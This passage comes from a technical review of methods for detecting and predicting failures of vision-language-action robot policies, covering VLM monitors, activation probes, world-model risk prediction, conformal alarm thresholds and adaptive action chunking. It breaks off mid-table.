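A detector trained on some kinds of failure, such as dropped bowls, may not recognize others, such as a jammed drawer. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek lost at most 5 percentage points of balanced accuracy in four of its five settings, but 14 points on VLABench, and SAFE-MLP's AUROC on the real arm fell from 0.87 to 0.64. Gu and colleagues think that the failures on the real arm were more varied.

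A policy doesn't necessarily fail in a new way on a new task. In LIBERO, π0-FAST mostly failed by swinging the arm into odd positions, and OpenVLA mostly failed by freezing or shaking in place. A detector that has learned to recognize a frozen arm can do so in any task. These experiments withheld some tasks from training but did not withhold types of failure, so they provide little evidence of how a supervised detector would respond to a failure unlike any in its training data.

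These studies also compare supervised detectors with success-only ones less directly than they seem to. Gu and colleagues gave their novelty baselines failed rollouts as well as successful ones, for example by subtracting the distance to failed examples from the distance to successful ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* did something similar. On its unseen LIBERO-Long tasks, STAC and ACE, which need no failures, reached balanced accuracies of only 0.49 to 0.62, compared with 0.83 and 0.89 for Hide-and-Seek. However, STAC and ACE used just ten samples per decision, far fewer than in their original tests. In Gu and colleagues' tests, STAC had the highest AUROC on unseen tasks with π0-FAST, and Rao and colleagues' accel score came close to a supervised detector.

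*VLA-FAIL* is a success-only option that takes less compute because it doesn't need to sample many chunks. The table gives its balanced accuracy in three tests with X-VLA and the results for its two component scores.

| Test | Novelty alone | Consistency alone | Either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Accepting an alarm from either score performed close to or better than the better score alone each time, and it did not require knowing in advance which score would work. In test A, the combination raised no false alarms but missed 48% of the failures.

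Success-only monitors are therefore the practical starting point for a new policy, which has few failures to learn from. Labelled failures can improve detection later, but a detector that uses a policy's features as input is specific to that policy. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two versions of π0 because the two versions had different features, so engineers may have to collect new rollouts and labels whenever they retrain the policy.

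## Monitoring progress and predicting consequences

Scores for spread, consistency and novelty can all miss a robot that stalls beside a bowl or carries it smoothly to the wrong plate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sorts VLA failures into ten classes, and these scores may miss at least four of them: acting on the wrong object, choosing the wrong destination, getting stuck, and working purposefully but too slowly. To detect these failures, a monitor needs some information about what the task requires and how far the robot has got.

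### Showing the video to a vision-language model

In Sentinel, Agia and colleagues combine STAC, their plan-consistency score, with a vision-language model (VLM). The VLM receives the video so far, at about one frame per second, with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Without the times, it would be hard to tell a slow robot from a stalled one. The VLM is prompted to write and answer its own questions about how the robot and objects moved, compare the progress with the time left, and finish with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does.

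| Task | STAC TPR | VLM TPR | Sentinel TPR | STAC false alarms | VLM false alarms | Sentinel false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly steady failures | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

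Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures overall, 18% more than either monitor alone. However, false alarms from the two monitors add up.

The results depended heavily on the VLM. In the cloth task, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised false alarms in at least 95% of successful rollouts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 16%. In the first box test, GPT-4o's false alarm rate was 9% and Claude's was 65%. The table uses the better model for each task, so it probably overstates performance. For the cloth task, it also uses a majority vote over several prompts, which lowered Claude's false alarm rate to 7%. When GPT-4o saw only the latest image instead of video, it flagged every successful box rollout as a failure.

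The VLM also raised its alarms late. For steady failures, the average alarm came 22 seconds into a 24-second rollout in the box task and 12 seconds into a 13-second rollout in the cloth task. These times come from recorded rollouts and apparently exclude the model's response time, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o in 2024. With that delay, the answer to a question asked at 22 seconds would arrive after the rollout had ended. Agia and colleagues argue that such failures don't need urgent intervention, which is reasonable for a stalled arm but less so for one about to put something down in the wrong place.

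Large general-purpose models can still be slow. *ProTracer* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose failures from recordings. Each episode takes 40 to 60 seconds, mostly for two calls to the model, and costs about $0.09. The system works offline, so its designers had little reason to make it faster. Specialised models are much faster. Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters that estimates task progress from robot videos, took 550 milliseconds with ten frames in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and 109 milliseconds with eight frames on a different GPU in *ReAP*.

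Another option is to call the VLM only once, at the start of a task. In *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), this call takes 7 seconds, and smaller networks then track the objects and check for anomalies in about 30 milliseconds per frame. Response time is therefore no longer a general obstacle to using a VLM, although a 14-second response is still realistic for some designs.

### Reading progress from the policy's activations

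A VLA already contains a vision-language model, so its internal activations may show how far the task has advanced. Bhardwaj and colleagues test this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations z_t in one layer. They train it only on successful demonstrations. At step t of a demonstration lasting T steps, the target is the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label anything by hand. At run time, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should remain if the rollout were proceeding at the average pace:

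$$s_t = \underbrace{w^{\top}z_t + b}_{\text{estimated share left}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)}_{\text{expected share left}}$$

Here μ_T is the average length of the successful demonstrations. A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule.

Suppose successful attempts at putting a bowl on a plate take μ_T = 200 steps on average, and the robot stalls at step 80 with 0.6 of the task left. If the probe's estimate stays at 0.6, the score is t/200 − 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, the alarm comes at step 120, 40 steps after the stall. In general, if the robot is on schedule when it stalls completely, detection takes the threshold times μ_T steps.

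The formula can also trigger the alarm just because an attempt runs long. If the robot confidently puts the bowl in the wrong place and the activations resemble those at the end of a successful attempt, the estimate falls to zero on schedule and the score stays near zero until step 200. After that, the expected share keeps falling below zero, so the alarm still comes at step 240. A slow but successful attempt would trigger it in the same way.

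Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe with π0.5 on 600 rollouts, half of them failures, from six VLABench tasks. People marked when each failure happened. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed rollouts from successful ones and for separating individual moments after a failure from normal ones.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | AUROC, rollouts | AUROC, moments | Time per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
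| Progress Probes | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as released | Yes | 0.779 | 0.666 | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | 550 ms |

The probe performs nearly as well as detectors trained on examples of failure, and it adds almost no computation to the policy's own. Its lower score on individual moments suggests that elapsed time may explain some of its success on whole rollouts, since failed rollouts usually last longer. It also detected failures late. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful rollouts, it had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Its mean detection time was 0.60 of the episode, compared with 0.53 for SAFE-LSTM.

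In 120 rollouts of six tasks on a real arm, the published average AUROC for individual moments was 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for the novelty score logpZO. An unweighted average of the published per-task results instead gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, so which method scores higher depends on how one combines the tasks. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. That can't be the full explanation, because a probe trained without this task scored 0.84 on it.

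### Scoring the predicted result of an action

A progress monitor has to wait until the robot has fallen behind. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out given actions, could in principle reveal a bad plan before the robot executes it. *ReAP*, from October 2026, predicts a compact description of the future scene instead of future images. Its training has two stages:

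1. A detector learns to turn the current camera images into a short vector z_t, and the vector into a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful rollout. In a failed rollout, it rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last.
2. The program freezes the detector and trains a predictor. The predictor receives the current features and the first H actions of the proposed chunk, A_t, and estimates how z will have changed after those actions.

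If L_t stands for the detector's more detailed image features and g for the predictor, then

$$\hat z_{t+H} = z_t + g(z_t, L_t, A_t), \qquad \hat r_{t+H} = \mathrm{head}(\hat z_{t+H})$$

The head is the frozen last part of the detector, so it scores present and predicted scenes on the same scale. The predictor's loss is the error in the predicted risk plus the squared distance between the predicted vector and the one computed H steps later. H is 10 for policies that output chunks of actions and 1 for OpenVLA. At run time, the present and predicted risks have separate thresholds, and either can raise the alarm.

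The table gives TWA, the accuracy measure that rewards early alarms, with each alarm time divided by the length of its rollout. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Policy and benchmark | Present frame only | Prediction only | Either | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.622 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
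| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.578 |

On a real robot, the monitor had the best TWA in two of three tasks, and SAFE-MLP had a higher TWA in the third, cloth folding. Prediction added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 milliseconds that π0.5 needed for each chunk. The alarms did not change the robot's actions.

### What prediction adds to the present frame

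Adding prediction helped only slightly, raising the TWA by 0.01 to 0.03 over the present-frame score alone. Part of that gain may come from having two chances to raise an alarm. At one threshold setting with OpenVLA, prediction was clearly better than the present-frame score, catching 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms, compared with 45 failures and 14 false alarms. Using both caught 62 failures but raised 21 false alarms. With π0, prediction did worse, catching 42 of 60 failures while the present-frame score caught 47, with two false alarms each.

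The benefit may come from the new information in the proposed action itself, since looking further ahead seems to add little. With π0, the predictor's TWA was 0.745 for a horizon of one step, 0.755 for ten and 0.736 for thirty. In one OpenVLA rollout, the gripper turned too far while grasping, and only the predictor raised an alarm.

*ReAP* tests this explanation by training the predictor with every action set to zero, which lowered its TWA on OpenVLA from 0.683 to at most 0.541. This drop overstates the value of the actions. The detector reached 0.671 without seeing any actions, and a predictor that ignored the actions and left z unchanged would do about as well, so something else must have gone wrong in training. A fairer test gave the original predictor actions from another rollout of the same task, and its TWA fell to 0.618.

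To measure lead time, the study used the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B to mark when each failure began. Alarms for detected failures came before that moment by an average of 8.1% of the rollout's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0, or about 43 and 24 steps in a failed rollout of 535 steps. These averages exclude missed failures, which were about 14 of 75 with OpenVLA and 13 of 60 with π0. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the marked start, by 5.0% with OpenVLA and 1.9% with π0.

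The rising training target seems to contribute more to this lead than the world model, which probably isn't the main source because OpenVLA's predictor looks only one step ahead. When the present-frame detector for OpenVLA was trained on a constant failure label instead, its mean detection time rose from 0.45 to 0.95, almost the end of the rollout.

### Tasks with thousands of steps

In a long task, one image may not show whether anything is wrong. An object on a table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot should have lifted it, and correct again once the robot has put it down. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its detector a history of predictions. Its world model starts from V-JEPA 2-AC, whose image encoder was trained on a very large collection of videos. *Foresight* keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new predictor on robot rollouts. For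 each new chunk of proposed actions, the predictor combines the actions with recent frames to produce a predicted vector. A small transformer then scores the sequence of vectors so far, whereas *ReAP* scores each moment separately.

| Benchmark | Average successful rollout | Foresight, AUROC | Best other, AUROC | Foresight, balanced accuracy | Best other, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
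| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The BEHAVIOR-1K tasks are set in a simulated home and include fetching hot dogs from the refrigerator and cooking them in the microwave. The lead on these tasks is large in balanced accuracy but modest in AUROC. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's alarm level to maximise balanced accuracy across the cross-validation folds, so the AUROC is the safer comparison. They do not report detection times, so it is unclear whether an alarm in a task of 8,557 steps comes early enough to save much work.

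The history was important in four tests on real robots, where the transformer reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93 and a version that scored each prediction separately reached only 0.50 to 0.59. Computing a score took 184 milliseconds on an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, and the world model took up nearly all of that time. That is fast enough for a robot that replans once a second, but a robot's onboard computer may be much slower.

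### When the world model is out of distribution

A world model is also learned, so it can be wrong in the same scenes as the policy. If every bowl in its training data rose with the gripper, it may predict a successful lift for a bowl that is about to slip, and the detector would then give the predicted scene a low risk. The world model may also predict something strange for a harmless new object and cause a false alarm. Neither *ReAP* nor Foresight estimates how reliable its own predictions are.

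The available tests suggest that this limitation is real. In one experiment, *ReAP* trained on seven LIBERO-Long tasks and evaluated on the other three, using successful rollouts of those three to set the thresholds. Balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when training covered all ten tasks. The novelty score RND did nearly as well, at 0.66. The predictions may also depend more on the current image than on the plan, since replacing the proposed actions with those from another rollout increased the predictor's squared error by only 13%.

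Foresight's detectors sometimes performed poorly on a policy they weren't trained on. A detector trained on π0.5's rollouts on a real arm had an AUROC of 0.94 when it monitored another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT's rollouts reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT does not. For example, after failing to pick up a toy lion, π0.5 may pick up the banana and then return to the lion. A detector trained without examples of such recoveries may classify them as failures. The tasks stayed the same in this test, so it doesn't show how Foresight would perform with new objects or rooms.

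Scoring the present frame as well gives some protection, because the detector can then flag a visible failure even if the world model didn't predict it. But the detector learned from the same rollouts as the predictor, so both may miss an unfamiliar kind of failure. An earlier monitor by Huihan Liu and colleagues (2024), which *ReAP* discusses, adds a novelty detector to its predictions. Another possible check is to compare each prediction with what the cameras show H steps later. A large difference would indicate that the world model is unreliable in this scene, but only after the robot has carried out the actions.

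## Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor needs an alarm threshold, and for a new policy engineers often have only successful rollouts to set it with. So they can't choose the threshold that best separates failures from successes, but they can limit how often the monitor interrupts a rollout that would have succeeded. Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution.

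### A threshold from ranks

With a constant threshold, a successful rollout causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so one number per rollout is enough:

1. Engineers collect M successful rollouts and record the highest score in each.
2. They sort these M values from lowest to highest.
3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ and use the value at rank k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

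Suppose a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts. If the program ranks its highest score together with the other M, it is equally likely to land in any of the M + 1 places. It lies above the threshold in M + 1 − k of them, so, ignoring ties,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{M+1-k}{M+1} \le \delta$$

With M = 50 and δ = 0.05, (M + 1)(1 − δ) is 48.45, which rounds up to rank 49. The threshold is therefore the second-highest value, and the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. The next value down would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

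With M = 10 rollouts and a 5% target, the formula gives rank 11, but there are only ten values. Using the highest value as the threshold gives a false-alarm probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. No finite threshold can guarantee 5% with fewer than 19 rollouts, or 1% with fewer than 99.

Experiments on real robots have often used fewer calibration rollouts. In the FIPER experiments, Römer and colleagues used ten per real task and averaged their results over ten values of δ from 0.01 to 0.10. With ten rollouts, the rank formula gives a finite threshold only for δ = 0.10. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% throughout, but in five of their eight real-robot configurations, only 12 to 18 rollouts set the width of the threshold band. They found that varying δ between 0.01 and 0.10 had little effect in the real-robot experiments, because with so few rollouts several values of δ select the same score.

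Some monitors use an ordinary quantile, which leaves out the "+ 1" in the formula. When Römer and colleagues tested VFD, they took the highest score from each of 10 or 20 rollouts and used the 0.9 quantile of those scores. If the 0.9 quantile of ten values is the ninth smallest, the expected false-alarm rate is 2/11, or about 18%, instead of 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* acknowledges that its uncorrected quantile makes the error rate only approximate. With hundreds of rollouts, the difference is negligible.

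### The luck of one calibration set

The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. If that set contains no awkward but successful grasps, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use it. The false-alarm rate for a given set follows a beta distribution, which for M = 50 and k = 49 has parameters 2 and 49. The table shows how widely the rate varies.

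| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Highest value | 9.1% | 0.5% to 26% |
| 50 | Second-highest value | 3.9% | 0.7% to 9.1% |
| 500 | 25th-highest value | 5.0% | 3.5% to 6.7% |

About 28% of calibration sets with 50 rollouts give a false-alarm rate above 5%.

A stricter rule accounts for this variation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on multi-agent control, uses a binomial distribution to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below its limit with a stated probability over calibration sets. For a robot monitor, using the highest of 50 calibration values as the threshold would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 92% confidence. Using the highest of 59 would raise the confidence to 95%. The stricter rule sets a higher threshold,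 so the monitor misses more failures.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) averages the thresholds from 32 random halves of its held-out successful rollouts, which makes the result depend less on any one random split. But all the halves come from the same collection, so if the collection is unrepresentative, the average will be too. An averaged threshold also has no fixed rank among the scores, so the simple proof no longer applies directly.

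### Thresholds that follow the task

A score often changes during a normal rollout. Römer and colleagues found that FIPER's scores were often lowest at the start. A constant threshold has to allow for the highest normal score, so the alarm can come late if trouble begins at a stage when scores are usually low.

Suppose the normal score rises from 1 at the first decision to 10 at the tenth, and successful rollouts stay within 1 of this line. A constant threshold has to be about 11 to avoid false alarms. If something goes wrong at the third decision and the score stays 3 above normal from then on, it passes 11 only at the ninth decision. A threshold set 1 above the normal score at each decision would raise the alarm at the third.

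FAIL-Detect, FIPER and *SAFE* all use a time-varying band of this kind, based on a method called functional conformal prediction. In its usual form, the program does the following:

1. It divides the successful rollouts into two groups, A and B.
2. From group A, it computes the mean score μ_t at each decision t and a relative width w_t.
3. For each rollout j in group B, with scores s_t, it finds the largest deviation above the mean, measured in units of the width.
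4. It sorts these deviations and picks the one at the conformal rank, q. The threshold at decision t is μ_t + q·w_t.

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s^{\,j}_t-\mu_t}{w_t}, \qquad \text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$$

Each rollout in group B again contributes one number, so the rank argument still works, with the size of group B in place of M. Xu and colleagues used a constant w_t, which gives a band of equal width, and also a w_t that varies by decision. The varying w_t is the largest deviation at that decision among the less extreme rollouts in group A, so the band is wider where successful rollouts differ more. FIPER's published formula uses deviations in both directions, so unusually low scores can also widen the band. This keeps the guarantee but may delay alarms.

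The program needs two groups of rollouts because a mean fits the rollouts used to compute it better than it fits new ones. With ten rollouts, a new score at a given decision typically deviates from the mean by about 11% more than the ten scores used to compute it. In Foresight, Zhang and colleagues describe computing the mean, the relative width and the final quantile from the same calibration rollouts, so the standard proof does not cover their band.

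Dividing the data is a problem when the calibration set is small. If engineers split ten rollouts evenly, only five remain to set the width, and the lowest false-alarm rate they can guarantee is 1/6, or about 17%.

A band also relies on successful rollouts following a similar schedule. Römer and colleagues give the example of a policy that grasps an object on the second attempt. Its later scores are normal but come at an unexpected time, so they may cross the band. Few calibration rollouts reach the latest decisions, so the band at that stage depends on little data or on how the program fills in missing scores. A constant threshold may work better when a task can be done in several orders or at several speeds.

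### Which thresholds keep the guarantee

FIPER had its best timestep-wise accuracy with a threshold that has no guarantee. The main text defines this threshold at each decision as the 1 − δ quantile of the calibration scores at that decision, but an appendix describes it as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, based on a normal distribution. Both versions limit false alarms at each decision, not over a whole rollout. The difference can be large. In OpenVLA tests by Zhu and colleagues, many more successful rollouts had crossed the threshold at some point than were above it at the 60th action.

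The table summarizes the options, with n for the number of rollouts that set the final quantile.

| Threshold | Expected false-alarm rate per rollout |
|---|---|
| Constant, with the conformal rank | At most δ |
| Band from two groups, with the conformal rank | At most δ |
| Either of these with an ordinary quantile | Less than δ + 1/(n + 1) |
| Band from one group | No standard bound |
| Separate quantile at each decision | No bound |

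FIPER could raise alarms earlier because it gave up the guarantee, and Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

Combining scores also affects the bound. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores are both high, which can't happen more often than each score is high on its own, so each score can use the full δ. Monitors that raise an alarm when either score is high can have up to twice the false-alarm rate. Keeping the total at 5% would mean allowing each score 2.5%, which requires at least 39 calibration rollouts instead of 19.

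The calibration rollouts must also be new to the detector. Römer and colleagues trained FIPER's novelty detector on the same rollouts they used to set its threshold, and acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate sets. The detector has learned to give low scores to the rollouts it trained on, so the threshold is probably too low for new ones. They suggest that separate and larger sets might bring the false-alarm rate closer to its target.

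### What the guarantee covers

With a correctly set threshold, the probability of an alarm at any point in a new successful rollout from the same distribution as the calibration set is at most δ. This probability is an average over both calibration sets and new rollouts.

The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that ignored the robot and drew one random number per rollout would satisfy it at δ = 0.05 and catch about 5% of failures. The detection rate depends on the quality of the score, and measuring that rate requires some failed rollouts.

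A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 rollouts, and the monitor flags 5% of those successes and 60% of the 50 failures. It raises about 48 false alarms and 30 correct ones, so 39% of its alarms are right. *SAFE* describes a score outside the band as a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − δ, which is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are right.

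The false-alarm bound also depends on which rollouts engineers select for calibration. STAC's calibration sets left out successful rollouts with visible jitter, so its bound applies to smooth successes. Jittery successes may trigger the alarm more often.

### When scenes, tasks or the policy change

The rank argument fails if new rollouts come from a different distribution. A darker room can raise every score without causing a failure. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior as other causes of distribution shift. Retraining the policy can also change its motions and the internal features that many monitors use to compute their scores. In the FIPER tests, even the conformal thresholds flagged 13% to 16% of successes, more than any of the intended rates. Römer and colleagues attribute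 this partly to the many changed scenes in the tests.

New tasks cause the same problem. *SAFE* sets its band on tasks from the detector's training set and then applies it to other tasks. Ma and colleagues do the same in FailureSpot, calibrating on three tasks and testing on seven others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* says the required assumption holds only approximately for new tasks, but that this approach is standard because those tasks are not available during calibration.

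One remedy is to calibrate each task separately, as Römer and colleagues did for VFD. This helps even when every task is familiar, since a pooled bound limits only the average false-alarm rate. With ten equally common tasks, a 5% average could mean no false alarms on nine tasks and a 50% rate on the tenth. But separate calibration is hardly practical for a VLA, because a 5% guarantee for each of ten tasks takes at least 190 successful rollouts, and engineers have to collect them again whenever they retrain the policy.

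Another option is to include harmless changes in the calibration set. If half of the calibration rollouts come from changed scenes and the overall false-alarm rate is bounded at 5%, the rate in changed scenes can be at most 10%, because those scenes make up half of the average. This limit holds only for the kinds of change in the calibration set, in the same proportions. Including changed scenes also tends to raise the threshold, so the monitor may miss more failures in ordinary scenes.

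In SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues tested the effect of including changed scenes and reworded instructions in the calibration set separately from the effect of changing the detector's training data. Changing only the calibration set raised F1 by 0.004 to 0.040 across four tests, while changing only the training data raised it by 0.010 to 0.175. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a better score, not a better threshold. These F1 values are averages over intended false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, most of which would be useless in practice.

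The same study reports the area under the curve of true positives against false alarms across those nine settings. By this measure, changing the calibration set helped more than changing the training data in three of the four tests. However, a rule that flags every rollout scored 0 instead of the usual 0.5, which suggests that the area covers only the part of the curve that the nine settings reached. If so, spreading the thresholds over a wider range could increase the area even if the score separated failures no better. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

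The false-alarm bound can still hold after a change if there is a known limit on how much the change can raise the score. For example, if a change raises a rollout's highest score by at most 2, raising a constant threshold by 2 keeps the bound. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses a related idea to handle updates to its controllers. But for a neural network that receives camera images, it would be hard to prove a useful limit on how much a new lamp or tablecloth can raise the score.

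Online methods adjust the threshold while the robot is in use. A simple rule raises it by 0.95 after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.05 after each successful rollout without one. One false alarm therefore offsets 19 successful rollouts without an alarm, so the long-run false-alarm rate settles near 5% even if conditions change, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. This rate is an average over many rollouts, and it can be much higher just after conditions change.

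The rule is hard to apply to robots because it depends on knowing which alarms were false. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether the rollout would have succeeded. Engineers could let some flagged rollouts continue where a failure would do little harm, or ask a person to judge. Xu and colleagues suggest adapting δ during a rollout as future work, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* calls for adaptive calibration or refitting in long deployments. Neither tests an online method, so this remedy is still largely a proposal for robot policies.

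## Changing how many actions are executed or sampled

A robot can respond to uncertainty without stopping. It can execute fewer actions before the policy predicts a new chunk, or the policy can sample several chunks and choose one. If the response was unnecessary, it uses some extra computation and may change the robot's plan, but it doesn't interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded, as a false alarm that stops the robot does.

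### Coherent motion or fresh images

With a long execution horizon h, the robot carries out one coherent motion but ignores new images until the motion ends. At 20 actions per second, h = 15 takes 0.75 seconds, during which a cube on a conveyor belt moving at 5 cm per second travels 3.75 cm. With h = 5, the cube travels 1.25 cm between decisions.

A short horizon h lets the policy react sooner, but each new chunk may follow a different plan. Suppose a robot has 40 steps before it must pass an obstacle, and the policy picks left or right at random for each chunk. With h = 20, it makes two choices, which conflict half the time. With h = 5, it makes eight, which all agree less than 1% of the time. This is a worst case, since trained policies often keep to one side.

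Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, analyze this trade-off by comparing a policy with a shorter horizon to one with a longer horizon. Let Δ be the longer policy's expected error on the last action of a chunk minus the shorter policy's. In simplified notation, their result is

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}}\,(1-q_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{new}}\,(1-q_{\text{new}}) - \alpha_{\text{old}}$$

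α_new is the benefit of seeing the most recent states, which only the shorter policy sees, and α_old is the benefit of earlier states that only the longer policy uses. Each ε is the largest error that a wrong guess about the missing states can cause, and each q measures how reliably a policy can infer those states, where 1 means it always can.

The best horizon depends on how predictable the scene is and how much old states matter. In a predictable scene, the policy with the longer horizon can infer the recent states from its own actions. Then q_new = 1 and Δ ≤ −α_old, so the longer horizon is better. If the scene is unpredictable and old states hardly matter, ε_old is close to zero and Δ is at least about α_new, so the shorter horizon is better.

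The best horizon also differs between tasks. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the VLA GR00T N1.5 with five fixed horizons h on 24 RoboCasa tasks. Average success was 47.0% with h = 2, 61.2% with h = 8 and 59.7% with h = 16. For moving an object from the counter to the sink, success rose from 6% with h = 2 to 26% with h = 16. For turning on the stove, it fell from 52% with h = 8 to 39% with h = 16.

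### Adaptive Action Chunking

Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), the method that Liang and colleagues propose, chooses h anew at every decision:

1. The policy samples 20 chunks in parallel.
2. For each future action, the program computes the entropy of the 20 samples. It adds separate terms for translation, rotation and the gripper, using the bell-curve formula for translation and rotation.
3. For each possible h, it averages the entropies of the first h actions. Call this average Ē_h.
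4. It finds the h after which one more action would raise the average most.
5. If that h would barely move the robot, it uses a longer one.

$$h^* = \max\Bigl(\arg\max_h\,(\bar E_{h+1}-\bar E_h),\; \xi\Bigr)$$

The lower limit ξ is the smallest number of actions whose total movement exceeds a set amount. Total movement is the sum of the distance moved, the rotation, and 1 if the gripper opens or closes.

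In a hypothetical chunk of eight actions, the samples agree on the first four, which bring the gripper to a bowl. From the fifth on, they disagree about where the fingers should close.

| Action | Entropy | Average so far | Increase if the next action is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
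| 7 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.50 | n/a |

The largest increase in disagreement among the samples comes after action 4. If the minimum movement is 3 units and each action moves the arm 1.2 units, the arm passes the minimum after three actions, so the robot executes four and replans. If each action moves it only 0.55 units, the arm needs six actions to pass the minimum, so the robot executes six, including two on which the samples disagree.

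AAC's choice of h depends on where in the chunk uncertainty grows, not on how uncertain the policy is overall. Adding the same amount to every entropy leaves h unchanged, and this is what happens when the spread of every position and rotation doubles. Early increases also count for more, because adding action h + 1 changes the average entropy by (E_{h+1} − Ē_h)/(h + 1), where E_{h+1} is that action's entropy and Ē_h is the average over the first h actions. A second action whose entropy is 1 above the average raises it by 0.5, while a seventh action whose entropy is 3 above the average raises it by only 0.43.

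In a LIBERO task with a bowl, AAC used long horizons while the arm approached, short ones around the grasp, and long ones again while it carried the bowl. The pattern is sensible, but the gain in success was small.

| Benchmark | Default, h = 16 | Best fixed horizon, h = 8 | AAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 59.7% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| LIBERO | 94.1% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

Just changing h from 16 to 8 therefore gives about two-thirds of AAC's gain over the default. The remaining 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points could be due to chance, since each RoboCasa average comes from 2,400 attempts and has a standard error of about 1 point. Choosing the best of the five fixed horizons for each RoboCasa task would give 64.8%, but this figure is too high because some horizons would be chosen partly for lucky results.

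On a real arm, AAC succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts, compared with 40 of 60 for the default horizon. Liang and colleagues tested no other baseline on the arm, so a shorter fixed horizon might have achieved some of the same improvement.

### Reading the horizon from the flow field

Ben-Ami and colleagues use AAC's rule but replace the sampled entropy with their flow-field score, which needs only one chunk. They score each action by applying the same formula to the part of the Jacobian that relates the action's velocity to its own partially denoised values. These scores add up to the score of the whole chunk. As in AAC, they average the first h scores for each h and look for the largest increase in that average.

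They tested this method with π0.5 on RoboCasa, with 100 attempts at each task.

| Method | Success | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
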